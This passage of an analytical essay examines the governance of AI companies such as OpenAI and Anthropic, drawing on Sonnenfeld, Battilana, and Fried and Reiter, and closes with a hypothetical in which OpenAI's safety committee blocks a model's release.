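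Enron's example suggests that the experts could also make the other directors lazy. If the bankers leave safety to Kolter and Christiano, and those two leave the finances to the bankers, nobody will see how a shortage of money might affect a safety decision. Sonnenfeld would have the directors swap roles from time to time, so that Vince has to work through a model's test results and Christiano has to work through a financing plan.

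Christiano looks like the kind of dissenter Sonnenfeld wants. When he joined, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The OpenAI Foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions." It is less certain that its other directors will listen. In 2001 Walter Hewlett, who knew the computer industry well and controlled 18 per cent of Hewlett-Packard's stock, opposed the company's merger with Compaq. Sonnenfeld recounted that the company dismissed his objections and then ridiculed him in public.

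### Boards built for two goals

Julie Battilana, who has studied hybrid organisations for about 20 years, thinks hybrid boards can work if their members and leaders suit the task. In *Strengthening Hybrid Board Governance*, she and her co-authors, Anne-Claire Pache and Chloe Lemmel-Hay, argue that many organisations have successfully combined social and commercial goals. They treat OpenAI's crisis as a reason to learn from those organisations rather than give up on the hybrid model.

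Battilana and her co-authors identified two features of effective hybrid boards. First, the members together have experience of both social and commercial work. A board drawn from only one side tends to neglect the other's goals. Second, at least one leader on the board works to connect the directors with each other, with the mission and with senior managers. Without that work, they found, mixed boards often split into social and commercial factions.

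Their main example is IDEES, a French temporary-work business with a social mission and a structure like OpenAI's. Its chair, Pierre Choux, met directors individually between board meetings and explained each side's views to the other. The directors had regular dinners together, and Choux invited senior managers to present their projects to the board. Much of this matches Sonnenfeld's 2002 article, which advised boards to break up factions and give directors access to company staff. Battilana puts more weight on who the directors are than Sonnenfeld does, but she agrees that a good mix of people is not enough.

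OpenAI only partly meets her first condition. The two bankers vote on both boards, but Kolter and Christiano vote only on the Foundation's. That leaves the two researchers freer to stop a release, but gives them less say in earlier decisions about money and strategy that could make a release hard to stop.

IDEES is also an easier case than OpenAI. Social enterprises like IDEES find temporary jobs for people who struggle to get work, so serving more customers usually also advances the mission. OpenAI's mission may require it not to sell a product at all. Good relations between directors would help them discuss such a decision, but the commercial side would still have to accept a large loss.

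Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School have a more basic objection. They compare OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's because in all three companies "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up for a social goal, according to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and governance risks*. Battilana's two conditions do not resolve this objection, since a board could meet both while its members were accountable only to one another.

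## Whether a board should answer to investors and employees

A board can answer to people by giving them the power to remove its directors, a right to hear what it has decided, or a chance to give their views beforehand. It may also consider their interests even if they have no say. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) uses accountability to investors to mean only the power to replace the people in charge.

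Sonnenfeld uses the word more broadly, and his demands vary by institution. He faulted Harvard's board for neglecting faculty, students and donors, so he evidently wants a university to inform and consult them. At companies, he thinks executives owe their first duty to shareholders, but he does not insist that shareholders be able to remove anyone, as his defence of SpaceX shows.

### Control that outside shareholders cannot check

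SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, went public in 2026 with supervoting shares, which give Musk and a few other insiders ten votes per share while other shareholders get one. Fortune (2026) reported before the sale that Musk would have 79 per cent of the votes with 42 per cent of the equity. CalPERS, a large Californian public pension fund, was among the investors who objected that this violated the principle of "one share, one vote."

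Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX’s supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, take the other side. They discuss Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, whose 1932 book is often cited by critics of supervoting shares. Berle and Means feared that when a company has many small shareholders, none of them can control its managers, and a hired executive with no stock can run it as a private fiefdom. Sonnenfeld and Tian think a founder with most of the votes solves this problem, because the founder has a fortune at stake and watches the managers. They see little problem if the founder's stake falls to 15 per cent of the company, since it is usually still most of what the founder owns.

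The argument works better for a founder who has handed over daily management. Musk runs SpaceX, so he both holds the votes and is the executive who needs oversight. The argument also fits poorly with Sonnenfeld's writing on Nvidia four months later, which defended a board's right to dismiss a very successful chief executive. Musk has enough votes to replace directors who tried to dismiss him.

Sonnenfeld and Tian also reject sunset clauses, which end a founder's extra votes after a fixed time, often between seven and 15 years. Among the ten best-performing companies with supervoting shares over two decades, more than half had controllers who had stayed past 20 years, and all of those controllers did better after their first ten years than during them. But choosing companies by their performance was bound to make their controllers look good. Sonnenfeld and Tian concede that supervoting shares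 are wrong for most companies, and they list warning signs, such as an ailing founder who refuses to leave. They want investors to judge each controller's record. But a good controller can become a bad one after investors have bought shares, and those investors can then do little except sell.

The column is probably the closest Sonnenfeld has come to saying who should control an AI company. He and Tian name AI as an industry suited to supervoting shares, because companies must spend heavily for years before they see a return. They praise Alphabet's founders for continuing to fund the AI laboratory DeepMind when Wall Street analysts wanted cuts. Nonprofit control also keeps investors from running the company, but for a very different purpose. Alphabet's founders wanted to spend more on AI than investors liked, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit may have to restrain the company.

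Sonnenfeld and Tian's reason for trusting controllers also does not apply to most mission guardians. Anthropic's trustees own no shares, and OpenAI's outside directors in 2023 had little or no equity in the business. They look like the hired executive with no stock. Anthropic's founders are more like the controllers Sonnenfeld admires. Each owned slightly less than 2 per cent of the company early in 2026, by Fried and Reiter's estimate, and together they now have just over half the votes on most matters. Sonnenfeld would probably trust the founders more readily than the trustees, though he has not written about either.

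### The quarrel with Nelson Peltz

Nelson Peltz runs Trian, an activist fund that buys shares in a company and then presses it to change. In 2024 he sought seats on Disney's board in a proxy fight, in which rival candidates compete for shareholders' votes. In *Nelson Peltz is America's most overrated activist investor*, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2024) counted 22 cases in which someone from Trian had sat on a company's board, and found that in 15 of them the company's shares did worse than the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They also thought Peltz knew nothing about entertainment.

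Trian wanted to count the whole period of its involvement in a company, not only its time on the board. Sonnenfeld and Tian replied that Trian's main fund gained 59 per cent from 2019 to 2023, while the index gained 87 per cent. This is good evidence that Peltz was overrated, though it cannot show how he would have done at Disney. Sonnenfeld and Peltz were also on bad terms. Gandel (2015), in *DuPont activist battle spreads from Wall Street to academia*, reported that Sonnenfeld had told Peltz to stop urging journalists to question his integrity.

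Sonnenfeld does not object to shareholder activism in general. In *How activist investors are deactivating with proxy battle losses* (2024), he and Tian praised the "original, heroic crusaders for shareholder value" who had exposed misconduct and cronyism decades earlier. They also saw good sense in the Disney shareholders' rejection of Peltz. SpaceX's other shareholders could not have defeated Musk in such a vote, because he could outvote them all.

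In these positions, Sonnenfeld seems to side with whoever he thinks will build the better business, whether that is the founder, the board or the shareholders. That test is hard to apply to a safety committee, because its best decision might cost the company a great deal of money and prevent a disaster that nobody would know had been avoided.

### A social mission at Salesforce

The software company Salesforce gives 1 per cent of its equity, 1 per cent of its product and 1 per cent of its employees' time to good causes. In *Biggest CEO successes and setbacks*, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2024) put its head, Marc Benioff, first among their chief executives of the year. They credited the programme with more than $240 million in giving and 3.5 million hours of community service. Salesforce's share price had also doubled in twelve months, and the activist funds that had bought its shares had "quietly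 surrendered."

So Sonnenfeld sees no contradiction between a social mission and ownership by investors. He does not always require a rising share price either. The same column honoured Karen Lynch of the pharmacy chain CVS for a plan to simplify and lower drug prices, in a year when CVS's shares barely moved.

But Salesforce's investors know roughly what its mission will cost them, and its charitable programme gives nobody the power to stop a product. OpenAI's mission could require it to give up its most profitable model, and nobody can determine that cost in advance. Sonnenfeld and Tian did not make this comparison, although their list of Salesforce's earlier stumbles included the purchase of Slack, which they called the "pet project" of Bret Taylor. Taylor had become chair of OpenAI's board six weeks earlier.

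### When staff and suppliers want profit too

OpenAI's founders gave its board the power to overrule investors. If investors could dismiss the directors for using that power, the directors would rarely use it. Employees know the technology, which could make them better judges, but OpenAI pays them partly in equity, and they were hoping to sell some of it when the board fired Altman.

Thrive Capital, an investment firm, bought the employees' shares in a sale that closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) gives these figures and reports that during the crisis outside investors were pulling out of employee share sales and considering marking the company's equity down to zero. The employees did not necessarily revolt over money. The directors had told them almost nothing,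 and many may have wanted Altman back. But the board could not tell from a letter with more than 700 signatures how many people were worried about the mission and how many about their shares.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" to describe how public companies shed their social commitments. Suppose a bidder plans to make a company more profitable by polluting, and so offers a high price for it. A small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, does not feel responsible for the pollution, and sells. Directors expect this, so they have the company pollute first to keep its share price up and deter the bidder.

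*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies the idea to private AI companies, where the pressure comes from key employees and suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic had limited their shareholders' control but given valuable equity to scarce engineers and to the technology companies that supply their computing power. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders." They want profit as much as any shareholder and can also cripple the business by leaving. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

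This supports Sonnenfeld's view that a company's formal rules explain only part of how it behaves. It gives much less support to his defence of supervoting shares. He and Tian trust controllers because the controllers' wealth depends on the company, while the Harvard Law Review's chapter gives the same dependence as the reason employees will push a company away from its mission. Both can be right, because someone with a large stake has equally good reason to stop managers from wasting money and to want a risky product on sale.

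It also complicates his advice to consult stakeholders. A board should hear what engineers know about a model but give less weight to their opinion on whether to sell it. The chapter suggests paying staff in shares, with the number depending on whether they meet safety goals, but concedes that such goals are hard to measure and that some dangers would appear only long after the shares paid out.

A strong reply to all this is that a board that cannot keep its staff and capital cannot protect its mission either, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023. Capital is now an even tighter constraint, because a company committed to hundreds of billions of dollars in leases cannot easily stop selling for a year. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its share offering disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure.

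The reply means that directors have to earn some support before they need it, not that the board must obey its staff and investors. Sonnenfeld's advice to inform and consult people can help directors earn that support, but it will not always be enough, because some employees and suppliers would oppose a costly decision however well the board explained it.

### Ben & Jerry's risk

Most critics expect mission guardians to give in to investors, but Fried and Reiter worry that guardians may also do too much. Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to let independent directors, who chose their own successors, protect the subsidiary's social mission. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Unilever soon lost almost $10 billion in market value, although it also published disappointing results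 around then. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities.

A year later Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the guardians hurt investors and also set back their own cause. They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed but most of the directors who fired him left, followed later by several safety-minded researchers.

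Fried and Reiter acknowledge that two cases are not many, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. The OpenAI case is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the lawyers who investigated the firing were right that safety concerns did not cause it, the directors were not sacrificing profit for safety. Fried and Reiter answer that double trouble followed whatever the motive was. That is a fair criticism of the directors' judgement, but it is little use for assessing a board that blocks a dangerous product.

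Peltz advised Unilever's chief executive in late 2021 to end the boycott, and joined the company's board the following July. In the 2024 column on Peltz, Sonnenfeld and Tian lamented that Unilever no longer led in corporate social impact, as it once had, and noted that its shares had trailed the S&P 500 by 14 per cent since he joined. So Sonnenfeld blames an investor for Unilever's troubles, while Fried and Reiter blame the guardians. Both accounts may be right, since they describe different years.

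Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement because a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, a power they call a kill switch. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who designed the trust, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the required majority grows over time, as the company's technology becomes more powerful. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the guardians can push in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far." He and Reiter doubt that investors would use the switch if humanity were really in danger. Their view assumes that investors would recognise the danger in time, but even the researchers who test a model may misjudge it.

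The risk of misuse also depends on who owns the stock. Most of the founders and employees, who can overrule the trust on Mowshowitz's reading, have a great deal of money in the company. Suppliers own stock too. In the November offering, Google bought about $10 billion and Broadcom, which sells Anthropic computing equipment and offers to finance it, bought about $1 billion, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026). The Harvard Law Review's chapter warned about superstakeholders like these.

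Fried and Reiter agree with Sonnenfeld that people with money at risk tend to be more careful with a company. They doubt that either crisis would have happened if the directors had answered to such people. But Fried would not rely on the character of today's leaders, and he told Gioino that designers must "imagine successors who are not as congenial." Sonnenfeld and Tian would leave a successful founder in control indefinitely, which makes the quality of the next controller largely a matter of luck.

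### If OpenAI's safety committee blocked a model

Suppose OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee halts a model that the company expects to earn billions of dollars. The model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds, but Kolter and Christiano do not trust the tests.

Investors would object first, but they could do very little. OpenAI's charter protects directors from any liability for following its mission-only rule on safety, so a lawsuit would probably fail. Fried and Reiter think the investors' limited power to remove directors has "little bite", because the Foundation chooses the replacements. That power also does not extend to Kolter or Christiano, since neither is a director of the commercial company.

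The Foundation's other directors are a bigger threat to the decision. Most of them also sit on the commercial board, and they could presumably put different people on the committee. They would have a motive, because a higher share price gives the Foundation more money for the causes they choose. The attorneys general could intervene if the directors abandoned the mission, but Fried and Reiter suspect that they may lack the means or political strength to do so.

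Employees have no vote, but they might matter most. Engineers who had spent a year on the model could take their knowledge to a competitor and build something similar. The delay could also cost them a lot of money if OpenAI were about to go public. Microsoft could press its case as both a supplier and a shareholder.

Sonnenfeld has not discussed such a case, but his criticism of Harvard suggests he would want the committee to establish the facts through people who do not report to the managers launching the model. He would probably also want it to hear Altman's side before deciding, tell employees and major investors before they read the news elsewhere, and afterwards explain its reasons and what would change its mind. None of this gives investors or staff a veto. His rule that shareholders come first would not apply, because the charter excludes it.

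The explanation is the hardest of these demands to meet. If the model could help people break into computer networks, a full account of the danger might show attackers where to start. The committee could publish its conclusion and its conditions for release, and show the evidence in confidence to the attorneys general and a few outside experts. Staff would then have to take part of the case on trust while they waited and their shares lost value. Consulting them earlier would help build that trust, but it would also give anyone determined to release the model more time to organise.
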